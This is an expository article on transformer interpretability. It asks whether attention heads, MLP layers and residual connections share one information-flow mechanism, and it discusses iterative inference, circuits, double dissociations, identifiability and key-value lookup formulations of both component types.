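# Whether One Shared Mechanism Explains Information Flow Across Transformer Components

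## The parts of a transformer and the idea of a shared mechanism

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of every possible next token at each position. It keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position, and a stack of layers updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which contains several attention heads that run in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which is a small network with one hidden layer. A residual connection adds each sublayer's input to its output. Here, "component" means an attention head, an MLP layer or a residual connection.

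Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, disagree about how to describe these changes. Some treat the contributions of all component types as one process, usually the gradual integration of context over many layers. This is a component-general account. Others give a component-specific account, in which the components do different jobs and share only a vector. Some relevant facts are true of every transformer by construction, trained or untrained, so they cannot settle the dispute.

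### One token through one layer

If each word in the phrase "the river bank" is one token, the model looks up a learned vector for "bank", called its embedding and written $x_i^0$ for position $i$. The layers update this vector but keep its length the same, from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all layers read from it and write to it.

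Layer $l$ begins by making a normalised copy $\tilde{x}$ of each incoming vector, which brings it to a standard scale. Each head $h$ then turns the copy at "bank" into a query, turns the copy at every position up to and including "bank" into a key, and compares query with keys. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the two steps of a head in this form:

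$$a_{ij}^{l,h}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{(\tilde{x}_i^{l-1}W_Q^{l,h})(\tilde{x}_j^{l-1}W_K^{l,h})^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{head}_i^{l,h}=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,\tilde{x}_j^{l-1}W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}$$

The attention weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to one, and they set how much position $i$ takes from position $j$. The product $W_VW_O$ sets what the head reads there and in which direction it writes. A head that puts most of its weight on "river" therefore adds some transformed part of the "river" vector to the stream at "bank". The residual connection adds the old state to the heads' outputs, and the MLP layer does its work on the result:

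$$m_i^{l}=x_i^{l-1}+\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{head}_i^{l,h},\qquad x_i^{l}=m_i^{l}+g(\tilde{m}_i^{l}W_{\mathrm{in}}^{l})W_{\mathrm{out}}^{l}$$

The MLP layer reads only the vector at "bank". Each column of $W_{\mathrm{in}}$ is a pattern that the vector may match, the nonlinear function $g$ turns the match into an activation, and $W_{\mathrm{out}}$ holds the vector that each activation adds to the stream. Since the vector at "bank" now contains information from "river", a hidden unit (a neuron) could respond to the two words together and add a direction for the waterside sense of "bank". *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) treats both heads and MLP layers as lookups, and the mathematical arguments for a shared mechanism build on this similarity.

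*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) gives the same two-step update for a model with a gated MLP, again applying normalisation to each sublayer's input and never to the stream. Pythia models instead run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP reads $x^{l-1}$ without the attention output from the same layer. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia with model families that run the two in sequence and found most of the phenomena they studied in both.

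### The sum of all outputs

Because each layer only adds, one can substitute each layer's equation into the next and arrive at a single sum for the final state:

$$x_i^{L}=x_i^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathrm{head}_i^{l,h}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\mathrm{MLP}_i^{l}$$

A model with 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, the shape of the smallest GPT-2, has 144 head terms, 12 MLP terms and one embedding term, for a total of 157. The expression is a sum because of the residual connections, which add no term of their own. To get a prediction, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix $W_U$, which yields one score (a logit) per vocabulary entry. This step is linear apart from the normalisation, so the logits split into the same 157 parts.

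The terms are not independent of each other, though. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a model of two attention layers, one head each, whose attention patterns stay fixed. Writing $W_{OV}$ for the product $W_VW_O$ and leaving out normalisation, the logits are

$$xW_U+xW_{OV}^{1}W_U+xW_{OV}^{2}W_U+xW_{OV}^{1}W_{OV}^{2}W_U$$

The last term is the first head's output after the second head has read it and passed it on. In the plain sum of outputs, this term is part of the second head's entry, which doesn't show the first head's role. A component's entry therefore includes its direct contribution but not its influence on later components. Elhage and colleagues measured such two-head terms in a small attention-only model and found that they contributed little, but expected them to matter more in larger models. The number of possible chains of heads also grows quickly with depth.

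Normalisation adds a second complication. Ferrando and colleagues write the usual version, LayerNorm, as

$$\mathrm{LN}(z)=\frac{z-\mu(z)}{\sigma(z)}\odot\gamma+\beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, and so is scaling by $\gamma$. Dividing by $\sigma$ is not, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector and hence on every component at once. The usual remedy, which *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes, is to treat $\sigma$ as a constant at the value it had in the run. The output of that run stays the same, and the split into components becomes exact for it.

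The remedy does not give the effect of a change. Suppose $\sigma$ falls from 10 to 8 when a researcher deletes one large head output. Every surviving term in the final sum then counts for a quarter more than before, although no other component has changed what it writes. The same division happens at the input of every sublayer, so contributions that pass through different layers have different scale factors, and Elhage and colleagues warn that they are hard to compare. Probabilities are even harder to split because, as *IG-Lens* (2026) points out, the softmax that turns logits into probabilities is strongly nonlinear. The paper offers an exact split of probability across layers by integrating gradients along a path through both the softmax and the normalisation. Contributions can therefore add up exactly, but only for a chosen quantity and a chosen reference.

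### What the architecture settles before training

Even with random weights, attention is the only component that can move information between positions. Without attention sublayers, the model predicts the next token from the current token alone (and, in some models, its position), however many MLP layers remain. Elhage and colleagues examine the simplest case, a transformer with no layers, which just multiplies an embedding by the unembedding matrix. At best, it can reproduce bigram statistics, or how often one token follows another.

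An MLP layer applies the same function to each position separately. It can respond to combinations of features in ways that a head's value path cannot, because with fixed attention weights a head's output is linear in the normalised vectors it reads. A head typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, while an MLP layer usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

The residual connection has no weights and passes the old state on unchanged, so anything a component writes stays in the stream until another component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point nearly opposite to their input weights, and in some heads that mostly attend to the current token. They also considered treating the residual connection as an extra "identity" head that attends to its own position and copies the content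 there, which would make the algebra tidier. They decided against it because the stream "really does have different properties than attention heads".

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the common summary that attention mainly routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform features and retrieve facts. The equations imply that attention carries information across positions, whereas fact retrieval in MLP layers is an empirical finding about trained models. Anyone proposing a component-general account has to accept that attention moves information across positions and MLP layers do not, and argue that this difference does not matter at the level where the account describes the process.

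### Where the two hypotheses come from

The component-general side draws on the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer slightly adjusts a running guess to bring it closer to the final output. The hypothesis began with image classifiers. By 2016 researchers had built residual networks with a hundred or more layers, and the behaviour of these networks didn't fit the view that each layer computes a new level of abstraction. Deleting any layer from a 15-layer network without residual connections raised its error on a ten-class task to about 90%, which is chance. Deleting a layer from a residual network, or shuffling some of its layers, raised the error only slightly.

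Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, proposed that successive blocks refine an estimate of the same features. If $A_i$ is the value towards which feature $i$ converges and $a_i^k$ is its value after block $k$, their condition is that the error averages out to nothing over the data:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k-A_i]=0$$

The update a block adds must therefore average zero too. Greff and colleagues checked the condition on a 50-layer residual network with 5,000 validation images. The network has four stages, each a group of blocks that share one width. In the first three stages, the mean error was close to zero and its spread shrank from block to block. In the fourth, the estimates were too low. They claimed refinement only within a stage. Between stages, a projection changes the width, and they expected the representation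 to jump to a new level there. A transformer keeps one width throughout, so applying their idea literally would make the whole stack a single stage.

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave the idea a different formal core. They expanded the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ around the hidden state $h_i$, with $F_j$ for the update that block $j$ adds:

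$$\mathcal{L}(h_L)\approx\mathcal{L}(h_i)+\sum_{j=i}^{L-1}F_j(h_j)\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}(h_j)}{\partial h_j}$$

Training lowers the left side, so it favours updates that point against the gradient. Each block therefore takes something like a gradient descent step on the hidden state instead of the weights. The approximation holds only where updates are small. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between update and gradient and found it negative in all blocks, most clearly in the later ones.

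Other measurements by Jastrzębski and colleagues are evidence against a single process. In two of their four architectures, the first few blocks changed the representation by up to twice its own length, and deleting the first block ruined accuracy. They concluded that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later blocks tend to refine them. If every block took the same step, all the blocks should be able to share one set of weights, but naive sharing made the networks worse, and the fixes the researchers tried only partly solved the problem. The founding work on iterative inference therefore already showed two kinds of behaviour, one in early blocks and one in later blocks. It also could not test whether different kinds of component share a process, because the residual blocks in these networks are all convolutional, without attention.

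As Lad and colleagues describe the hypothesis for transformers, each layer moves the hidden state towards lower loss by gradually shaping the next-token distribution. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) goes further and treats depth as mainly the number of refinement steps applied to a shared state.

The circuit hypothesis is a component-specific account. Elhage and colleagues brought it to transformers from an earlier project on vision models. A circuit is a small set of components with distinct roles that together carry out a task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states the current version, in which heads and MLP layers are nodes in a graph, the residual stream provides the edges, and a circuit is a sparse part of that graph responsible for a given behaviour.

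The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "Mr Dursley" and later "Mr" again, a model should predict "Dursley". In the two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a head in the first layer adds information to each position about the token before it, so the position of "Dursley" also encodes "Mr". A head in the second layer, the induction head, attends from the new "Mr" to positions preceded by "Mr", and copies the token there, "Dursley". Neither head can do this alone. The evidence is strong for these models, and the same heads completed repeated strings of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics don't help. But the models had no MLP layers, which by the paper's count hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

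Researchers disagree about how far the two hypotheses conflict. Lad and colleagues present them as opposed and say it is unclear how specialised circuits fit with iterative refinement. Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger (2026) call them "non-competing" in *Is One Layer Enough?*, a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data. *IG-Lens* relies on both, because it treats the residual stream as a running estimate of the next token and bases that reading on the additive structure that Elhage and colleagues described. The mild versions of the hypotheses are compatible, since a claim about how the estimate develops over depth and a claim about which component does what can both be true of one model. They conflict if iterative inference is taken to mean that components do interchangeable work, so how much a result shows depends on which version of the claim it tests.

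### Why a shared vector does not show a shared mechanism

Every head and every MLP layer adds a vector to the stream, but this is true for any weights, including random ones. The additive sum is therefore not evidence of what training produced, so it doesn't support the component-general account.

Components can also add to the same vector with little effect on each other's work. Elhage and colleagues note that heads can easily write to entirely separate subspaces, or sets of directions, within the stream. *Talking Heads* describes trained models in which early layers write features into low-rank subspaces that later layers read. One such channel in GPT-2 has only three dimensions. The mechanism studied in *Talking Heads* selectively inhibits items in the context. Copying a word, suppressing a word and deleting an old feature are all done by adding to the stream.

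The first head in the induction circuit is an even clearer case. It writes information that steers where a later head attends, and it can do this without itself changing the next-token prediction. Calling the two heads' work "integration of context" explains little, because the phrase covers anything attention could do. To be informative, an account that applies across components must identify something their contributions share beyond their format, such as a common direction, target or effect when removed.

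The additive format is no better as evidence that blocks do separate jobs, since blocks that all took the same small step would produce the same kind of sum. Even if a transformer uses several mechanisms, they need not divide between attention and MLP. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models run many different mechanisms in parallel, from verbatim recall to compact general rules, and sort them by sophistication rather than component type.

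Researchers need measurements on trained models to decide between the accounts, and most of these measurements use one of four methods. A lens turns an intermediate residual vector into a prediction over the vocabulary. The best-known lens, the logit lens, applies the model's own final unembedding to that vector, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as the sense of a word, from a model's activations. Ablation removes a component's output, or replaces it with zero or an average, to see what changes. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to test what that activation causes.

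## What each account predicts and what would count against it

A measurement can decide between the two accounts only if at least one possible outcome contradicts one of them. "The components share one mechanism" is too vague to test this way because it could mean at least four things. From weakest to strongest, these are that the components share a format, that their updates serve one objective, that they integrate information over depth in the same way, and that they are interchangeable in function. Evidence for a weaker claim doesn't count as evidence for a stronger one, and a result that refutes a stronger claim may not refute the weaker ones.

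| Claim | Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared format:** every head and MLP layer adds a vector to the same residual stream. | The embedding and all component outputs sum to the final state. | A remainder in the sum, which the architecture of a standard transformer makes impossible. |
| **Shared objective:** all updates tend to lower one quantity, usually the next-token loss. | Averaged over ordinary text, the updates of heads and of MLP layers both point against the gradient of the loss. | One component type whose updates point along the gradient, or have no consistent relation to it. |
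| **Shared integration:** attention and MLP sublayers build up contextual information in the same gradual way. | In single examples, the information grows in small steps at both kinds of sublayer, and patches to either kind rank tasks alike. | Large steps at only one kind of sublayer, or a double dissociation between the two kinds. |
| **Interchangeability:** components can do one another's work. | After equal retraining, a component of one type replaces the other type with little loss. | The replacement fails where a fresh component of the original type succeeds. |

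The residual connection adds nothing of its own, so the last three claims compare only attention heads and MLP layers. The two are not fully interchangeable, because an MLP layer cannot move information between positions and so cannot replace a head that does. It is still an open question whether attention can perform the computation that MLP layers do within a position.

The shared objective also needs a precise definition. The gradient of the loss includes a component's effects through later layers. For example, the first head of the induction circuit can lower the loss through the later head that depends on it, even if a lens applied right after the first head shows no improvement in the next-word prediction. That lens result would refute the claim only if "serving the objective" means directly improving the intermediate prediction.

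The component-specific account predicts that interventions on different components change different abilities, and that a named circuit matters more than an equal number of other components of the same size. The account would lose its main support if every intervention harmed all tasks in the same proportions, or if random sets of heads mattered as much as the circuit.

### Effect sizes and double dissociation

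Suppose a patch to one layer's attention output restores twice as much correct behaviour as a patch to its MLP output. This is weak evidence against a shared mechanism, because the same mechanism can have a stronger effect in one component, for example if that component writes longer vectors. The pattern across tasks is more informative. The numbers below are invented, and each is the share of the gap between a failing run and a successful run that a patch closes.

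| Invented pattern | Patched component | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process, unequal strength | A | 40% | 40% |
| One process, unequal strength | B | 20% | 20% |
| Double dissociation | A | 60% | 5% |
| Double dissociation | B | 5% | 60% |

In the simplest model of a single process, the effect of patching component $c$ on task $t$ is a product:

$$E_{c,t}=s_c\,w_t$$

Here $s_c$ is how strongly the patch restores the process, and $w_t$ is how much the task depends on it. If every effect is a product $s_c w_t$, then $E_{A,1}E_{B,2}=E_{A,2}E_{B,1}$. With unequal strength, both sides equal 800. With the double dissociation, they are 3,600 and 25, so no values of $s_c$ and $w_t$ fit. A and B each have an average effect of 32.5% in that case, so comparing averages would have missed the difference.

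Real effects may not multiply exactly. A weaker assumption is that each task improves steadily as a patch restores more of the process. The component with the larger effect on task 1 must then have at least as large an effect on task 2, which the crossed numbers still contradict. A single dissociation doesn't contradict the assumption. If A closed 60% of the gap on task 1 and 5% on task 2, and B closed 24% and 2%, one process would fit the numbers exactly, with task 2 barely depending on it.

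*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a real case that resembles one process acting with unequal strength. The study removes attention heads to make a model's answers resemble those of people with Broca's aphasia, who speak haltingly in short phrases, or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but often makes little sense. When removing a head makes an answer more Broca-like, it usually makes the answer more Wernicke-like too, even though the two types of symptoms look like opposites in people. The median rank correlation between the two effects is 0.93 over 13 pairs of searches (range 0.49 to 0.99). The study compares only attention heads, so it cannot show that MLP layers would fall into the same order.

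In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of damaging attention and MLP components. In five models of about one billion parameters each, they set some or all of the weights in one attention or MLP matrix to zero, then had another language model score the output for 21 symptoms. Overall severity was similar, with at least one symptom in 56.8% of responses after attention damage and 59.4% after MLP damage. But MLP damage more often led to vague, formulaic or off-topic text, while attention damage more often led to problems with fluency and word form. This difference remained when they matched conditions by total number of symptoms, so unequal severity does not explain it.

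This counts against strict interchangeability. It is weaker evidence about shared integration, because a damaged model's errors do not show how information builds up over depth in an intact one. Roll and colleagues treat the damage as a stress test, not a picture of normal function. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the contrast returned only when they damaged several layers at once.

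### How far a double dissociation reaches

Psychologists have long used double dissociations to argue for separate mental processes, though some doubt the inference. Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce both single and double dissociations, for example when it helps one task and hurts another. A model that copies more from its context may be better at completing repeated text but worse at recalling a fact that the context contradicts. One patch that strengthens copying and another that weakens it would then produce a double dissociation through a single process.

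This objection does not apply to the invented double dissociation if the 5% effects are real. Both effects are zero without a patch, and B improves both tasks, so if one process drives them, both tasks must respond to it in the same direction. A improves task 1 more than B does, so it must restore more of the process and should close at least 60% of the gap on task 2, but it closes only 5%. If 5% is indistinguishable from zero, however, B may have pushed the process one way and A the other, each helping one task and leaving the other at its floor. Because the conclusion depends on the 5% effects, they need error bars as much as the larger effects do.

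Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter standard, the reversed association, in which performance on two tasks rises together across some conditions and moves in opposite directions across others. This standard still assumes that strengthening a process never switches from helping a task to hurting it. Transformers can violate this assumption. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) amplified one MLP layer's output while a model assembled a word from pieces, and the result got worse as the output rose above its normal strength. Researchers can check for such reversals by applying each intervention at several strengths.

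With many components, a researcher can make a state-trace plot, which shows each intervention's effect on task 1 against its effect on task 2. According to *State-trace analysis*, a paper on dissociations in a small neural network, a single curve suggests one process, and more than one curve suggests several. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2018) applied the method to psychology and found that much of the support for two systems of reasoning, and most of the support for two systems of category learning, disappears under realistic assumptions. The method suits transformers better than it suits people, because a researcher can intervene on hundreds of heads and MLP layers in the same model.

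Even points that fit no single curve show only that at least two quantities vary, and one mechanism can have two adjustable quantities. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* considers two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. Damage to the small unshared part of each could still produce a perfect double dissociation. Roll and colleagues also cite 1993 work by Plaut and Shallice in which graded damage to a small network without separate modules produced crossed deficits. A double dissociation between attention and MLP is thus strong evidence against interchangeability, since components with the same function should have the same effects. But it refutes only the versions of shared integration that attribute all the effects to one quantity.

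### Other refuting results and the controls they need

Abrupt steps in individual examples would count against gradual integration. An average over many sentences can hide these steps, because it rises smoothly even if information about the context arrives in one jump, at layer 5 in one sentence and layer 20 in another. The test therefore needs a separate curve for each example. It also needs the same measurement at positions where no relevant context arrives, to show how large ordinary fluctuations are. Steps that occur equally at attention and MLP sublayers would refute gradual integration but leave open whether the two types of sublayer work alike.

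Components that push the prediction in opposite directions would challenge the claim that they share an objective. For example, an attention sublayer might raise the score of the correct word and the MLP sublayer after it might lower that score. One such word is weak evidence, because an update that reduces overconfidence can lower the average loss even if it sometimes lowers the correct word's score. The test should therefore measure loss over many texts and compare each update's effect with that of a random vector of the same length added at the same place.

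We also cannot infer the sign of a component's effect from what it seems to track. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fitted two rules equally well, one that counts opening and closing brackets and one that requires proper nesting. Some heads attended to brackets according to whether they broke the nesting rule, and models with such heads usually followed that rule on new strings. Yet ablation showed that some types of these heads suppressed the rule. Ablation effects on familiar strings also correlated only weakly with effects on new ones, so a sign measured on one kind of data may not hold on another.

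The most direct evidence against interchangeability would be a failure to replace one component type with another. The replacement needs the same number of parameters and the same amount of retraining as the original, and a freshly initialised component of the original type has to succeed under those conditions. Otherwise, the replacement may have failed only because training was too short. Ablation can lead to the opposite error, because a component can look dispensable when later components compensate for its loss (self-repair).

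Any claim about a particular set of components needs a comparison with random sets of the same size. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares an intact model with one missing selected parameters and one missing random parameters. This separates the effect of losing the selected parameters from the effect of losing parameters in general. The study also spreads the selected parameters proportionally over layers and components, so that damage to one critical layer cannot produce the whole result.

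A claim about a component's role should be tested against simpler roles. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for attention heads in Pythia models that help settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" after "marinated" or "friendly". The clue came directly before the ambiguous word, so a head that always attends to the previous token would have seemed to be helping with meaning. To test for this, they subtracted each head's average attention to previous tokens, moved the clue further away by inserting phrases such as "kind of", and changed the clue's part of speech. The heads in the 14-million-parameter model were sensitive to these changes, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model continued to attend to the clue.

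### Several explanations can pass the same test

More than one explanation can pass even a well-controlled test. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets a given standard of evidence. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to check nearly every candidate.

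One network that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could build XOR from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as computing "x or y" and ruling out "x and y", or checking for "x without y" and for "y without x". Méloux and colleagues found 85 sub-networks that reproduced the output perfectly on their own. Each sub-network allowed an average of about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543.

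They also worked in the other direction, from the algorithm to the network. For each of two candidate algorithms, they looked for groups of neurons that carried its intermediate values. To test a match, they changed a value inside the network and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions, which usually count as the strongest evidence, therefore supported two different algorithms in the same network.

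As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations in the circuit-first search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions. Language models learn far more tasks than that, so they may have fewer rival explanations, but nobody can list all the candidates in a large model to check this. These small networks also had no attention, so the experiment cannot show how attention and MLP layers differ.

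Choosing the smallest circuit did not solve the problem, because many candidates were about equally small. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should have to account for the components it leaves out, or satisfy several independent criteria. The first requirement is hard to meet in language models. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once, partly because many behaviours depend on redundant pathways.

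A component-general account and a component-specific one can therefore both pass the same patching test. Méloux and colleagues note that some researchers would accept this as long as each explanation lets them predict and control the model's behaviour. To find out which account is true, researchers need an experiment for which the two predict different outcomes.

### Similar activations in Mamba-2

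Researchers often take similar activations as a sign of similar function. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested this inference on Mamba-2, a state-space model rather than a transformer. Mamba-2 keeps a compressed state and updates it token by token, instead of attending to all earlier tokens. A gate sets how strongly each token writes to that state, and the channels in each group, or head, share one gate.

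Some heads, which Jiang and Zhang call specialists, open their gates mainly for the marker that begins a text. The study distinguishes four kinds of token, including this marker and newlines, and dual heads open their gates for exactly two of them. For the dual heads as a group, the cosine similarity between gate activations for the marker and those for newlines was 0.89–0.90. This is weak evidence that these heads treat both as the same kind of boundary, because random sets of heads matched in size and depth reached 0.82–0.86, and heads that respond to three or more kinds of token reached 0.90–0.91 without being selected for this pattern.

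High cosine similarities are unsurprising here because most of the activations are positive. For example, the vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) differ in every entry but have a cosine similarity of 0.8. A high cosine similarity between attention outputs and MLP outputs in a transformer also means little without a comparison to random components of the same size and depth.

Ablation separated the groups better. Jiang and Zhang measured how much it increased the 2.7-billion-parameter model's loss when predicting newlines, in nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). On Wikipedia text, loss was 7.42 nats higher after removing the specialists than after removing random sets of the same size, but 5.79 nats lower after removing the dual heads than after removing their random controls. The contrast was much smaller on a second text collection, where loss was 1.57 nats above the controls for the specialists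 and 0.53 nats above for the dual heads.

Heads outside the specialist set also mattered. Jiang and Zhang chose a second set by taking the heads with the highest activations. Each set had 254 heads, with only 13 in common. On the first eight tokens of a text, removing the specialists raised the loss by 1.70 nats more than removing random controls did, and removing the second set raised it by 2.40. When the 13 shared heads were excluded, the rest of the specialist set still had an effect of 0.82 nats, but the rest of the second set had no effect distinguishable from zero. Both remainders had clear effects when the model had to predict newlines.

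For transformers, the study is best read as a warning about method, because it is uncertain how far its findings carry over. In four Pythia models, only 2–12% of heads met the dual criterion, against 27–35% in Mamba-2, and removing them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Jiang and Zhang suspect that the cause in Mamba-2 is the gate that many channels share, but head size and training data also differ between the models.

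### When a general account is too loose to test

An account becomes untestable when its defenders can translate any result into its terms. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for causal abstraction. This method uses a map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, and treats the network as running the algorithm if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network fits any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions.

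They also showed this on language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". With a sufficiently flexible map, Pythia models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm on 100% of interventions, even though they cannot do the task. Linear maps don't have this problem, but they assume that the model stores information linearly, which may be false. As training went on, a simpler map was enough for a perfect match, so the complexity of the map was also informative.

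"Gradual integration" can also be stretched to fit any measurement if a sudden jump counts as a large step of integration, a reversal counts as refinement, and a component with no effect counts as preparation. The component-specific account has the same problem if every unexpected effect is treated as a new role for the component. To test either account, researchers have to specify in advance which quantity it describes, how to read that quantity from activations, and how large a deviation is allowed. The account should also fit a trained transformer better than one with random weights. Li and colleagues added a further test by using attention patterns on familiar strings to predict how each model would treat strings it had never seen.

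## Mathematical arguments that attention and MLP layers are alike

One formula covers both attention heads and MLP layers, although their equations look different. Some researchers go further and rewrite one kind of component as the other, or treat both as steps of an optimiser. Like the additive sum, most of these arguments hold for any weights, so they can show that both kinds of component can do similar work, but not that trained models use them that way.

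### The key-value template

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Geva, Schuster and colleagues described an MLP layer as a memory. They call the pattern that each neuron matches its key, and the vector that it adds to the stream its value. *Every Component Is a Lookup* puts attention heads and MLP layers into the same form:

$$\text{output}=\phi(S)\,U=\sum_i \phi(S)_i\,u_i$$

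Here $S$ is a list of scores, one for each stored entry. The nonlinear function $\phi$ turns the scores into weights, and $u_i$ is the value of entry $i$. The entries are token positions for an attention head and neurons for an MLP layer.

Take the two-token text "river bank" and a residual stream with only two dimensions. The vector at "river" is (3, 0) and the vector at "bank" is (1, 1). To keep the sums short, suppose the head's matrices leave every vector unchanged, and ignore normalisation and the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$. At "bank", the head compares its query (1, 1) with both keys, and the dot products give scores of 3 and 2. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the head's output is

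$$0.73\,(3,0)+0.27\,(1,1)\approx(2.46,\ 0.27)$$

Now let an MLP layer with two neurons read the same vector, (1, 1). Their keys are (1, 1) and (1, −2), which give scores of 2 and −1. The nonlinearity here is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero, so the weights are 2 and 0. If the neurons' values are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the layer's output is

$$2\,(0,1)+0\,(1,0)=(0,\ 2)$$

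### Where the two lookups differ

| | Attention head | Standard MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Entries** | Token positions, so their number grows with the text | Neurons, so their number is constant |
| **Keys and values** | Computed from the context | Learned weights, the same for every text |
| **Scores** | Bilinear: a product of two residual vectors | Linear in one residual vector |
| **Nonlinearity** | Softmax, with positive weights that sum to one | ReLU or a smooth relative, applied to each neuron separately |

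If the text were "savings bank", the head's key and value at the first position would change, while the MLP layer's keys and values would stay the same. A head can therefore retrieve only what the context contains, whereas an MLP layer can add information stored only in the weights.

"Bilinear" means that the score is linear in the query's vector when the key's vector is fixed, and linear in the key's vector when the query's is fixed. Doubling both vectors in the example would quadruple the attention scores to 12 and 8, but only double the MLP scores. This difference matters when researchers trace influence between components. In the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, a head reads the sum of 144 terms, which are the embedding and 143 outputs from the 11 earlier layers. An attention score multiplies two such sums, so it splits into 20,736 products. The MLP layer that follows also reads the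 12 new head outputs, but a neuron's score splits into only 156 terms.

Softmax also makes each entry's weight depend on the other entries' scores. A higher score for "river" lowers the weight on "bank", and adding 1 to both scores leaves the weights unchanged. In the MLP, adding 1 to both scores would raise the output from (0, 2) to (0, 3).

Even within one component type, we can infer little about a component's function from the template. If the head in the example multiplied its values by −1, it would fit $\phi(S)U$ equally well, but it would write (−2.46, −0.27) and suppress what it previously copied.

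### An attribution method based on the template

*Every Component Is a Lookup* uses the template to trace a prediction back to the input tokens. The method, UNPACK, needs a single run of the model and no ablation. It works backwards:

1. Measure how much each component's output directly raises the score of the target word.
2. Divide a component's credit among the entries it read, according to how much each weighted value contributed.
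3. Divide each entry's credit among the earlier components that produced its score.
4. Repeat until the credit reaches the embeddings.

The test used the same task as Sutter and colleagues' experiment, with 100 sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Alice". Wang, Variengien and colleagues had already found a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

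The basic version of UNPACK treats attention and MLP layers alike and passes credit back only through the keys. With this version, "Alice" received the most credit in 1–21% of sentences, depending on the other settings. Passing credit through attention's queries and values as well raised this to 51–97%. Part of the shortfall came from the marker at the start of the text, which absorbs stray attention. Without the marker, the ranges were 38–58% with keys alone and 98–99% with queries and values included.

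The method thus worked well only with two extra routes that a standard MLP layer lacks. An MLP layer has no separate query, and its values are learned weights that no earlier component can change. The key-value rule mattered less for MLP layers. When a simpler rule based on vector lengths replaced it there, the share of sentences in which "Alice" came first fell only from 99% to 98% (both without the marker). But the task depends heavily on attention, so it is a weak test of the rule for MLP layers.

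UNPACK recovered the known circuit. In one analysis, it assigned credit for favouring the wrong answer, "Bob", over "Alice". The first "Bob" received 22.2% of the positive credit and the second only 7.3%, although they are the same token. In control sentences with three different names, the name in the position of the second "Bob" received 23.9% for promoting itself. The circuit therefore cancels most of the copying signal from the repeated name. The first mention also received more credit than the second in all five Pythia models tested, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

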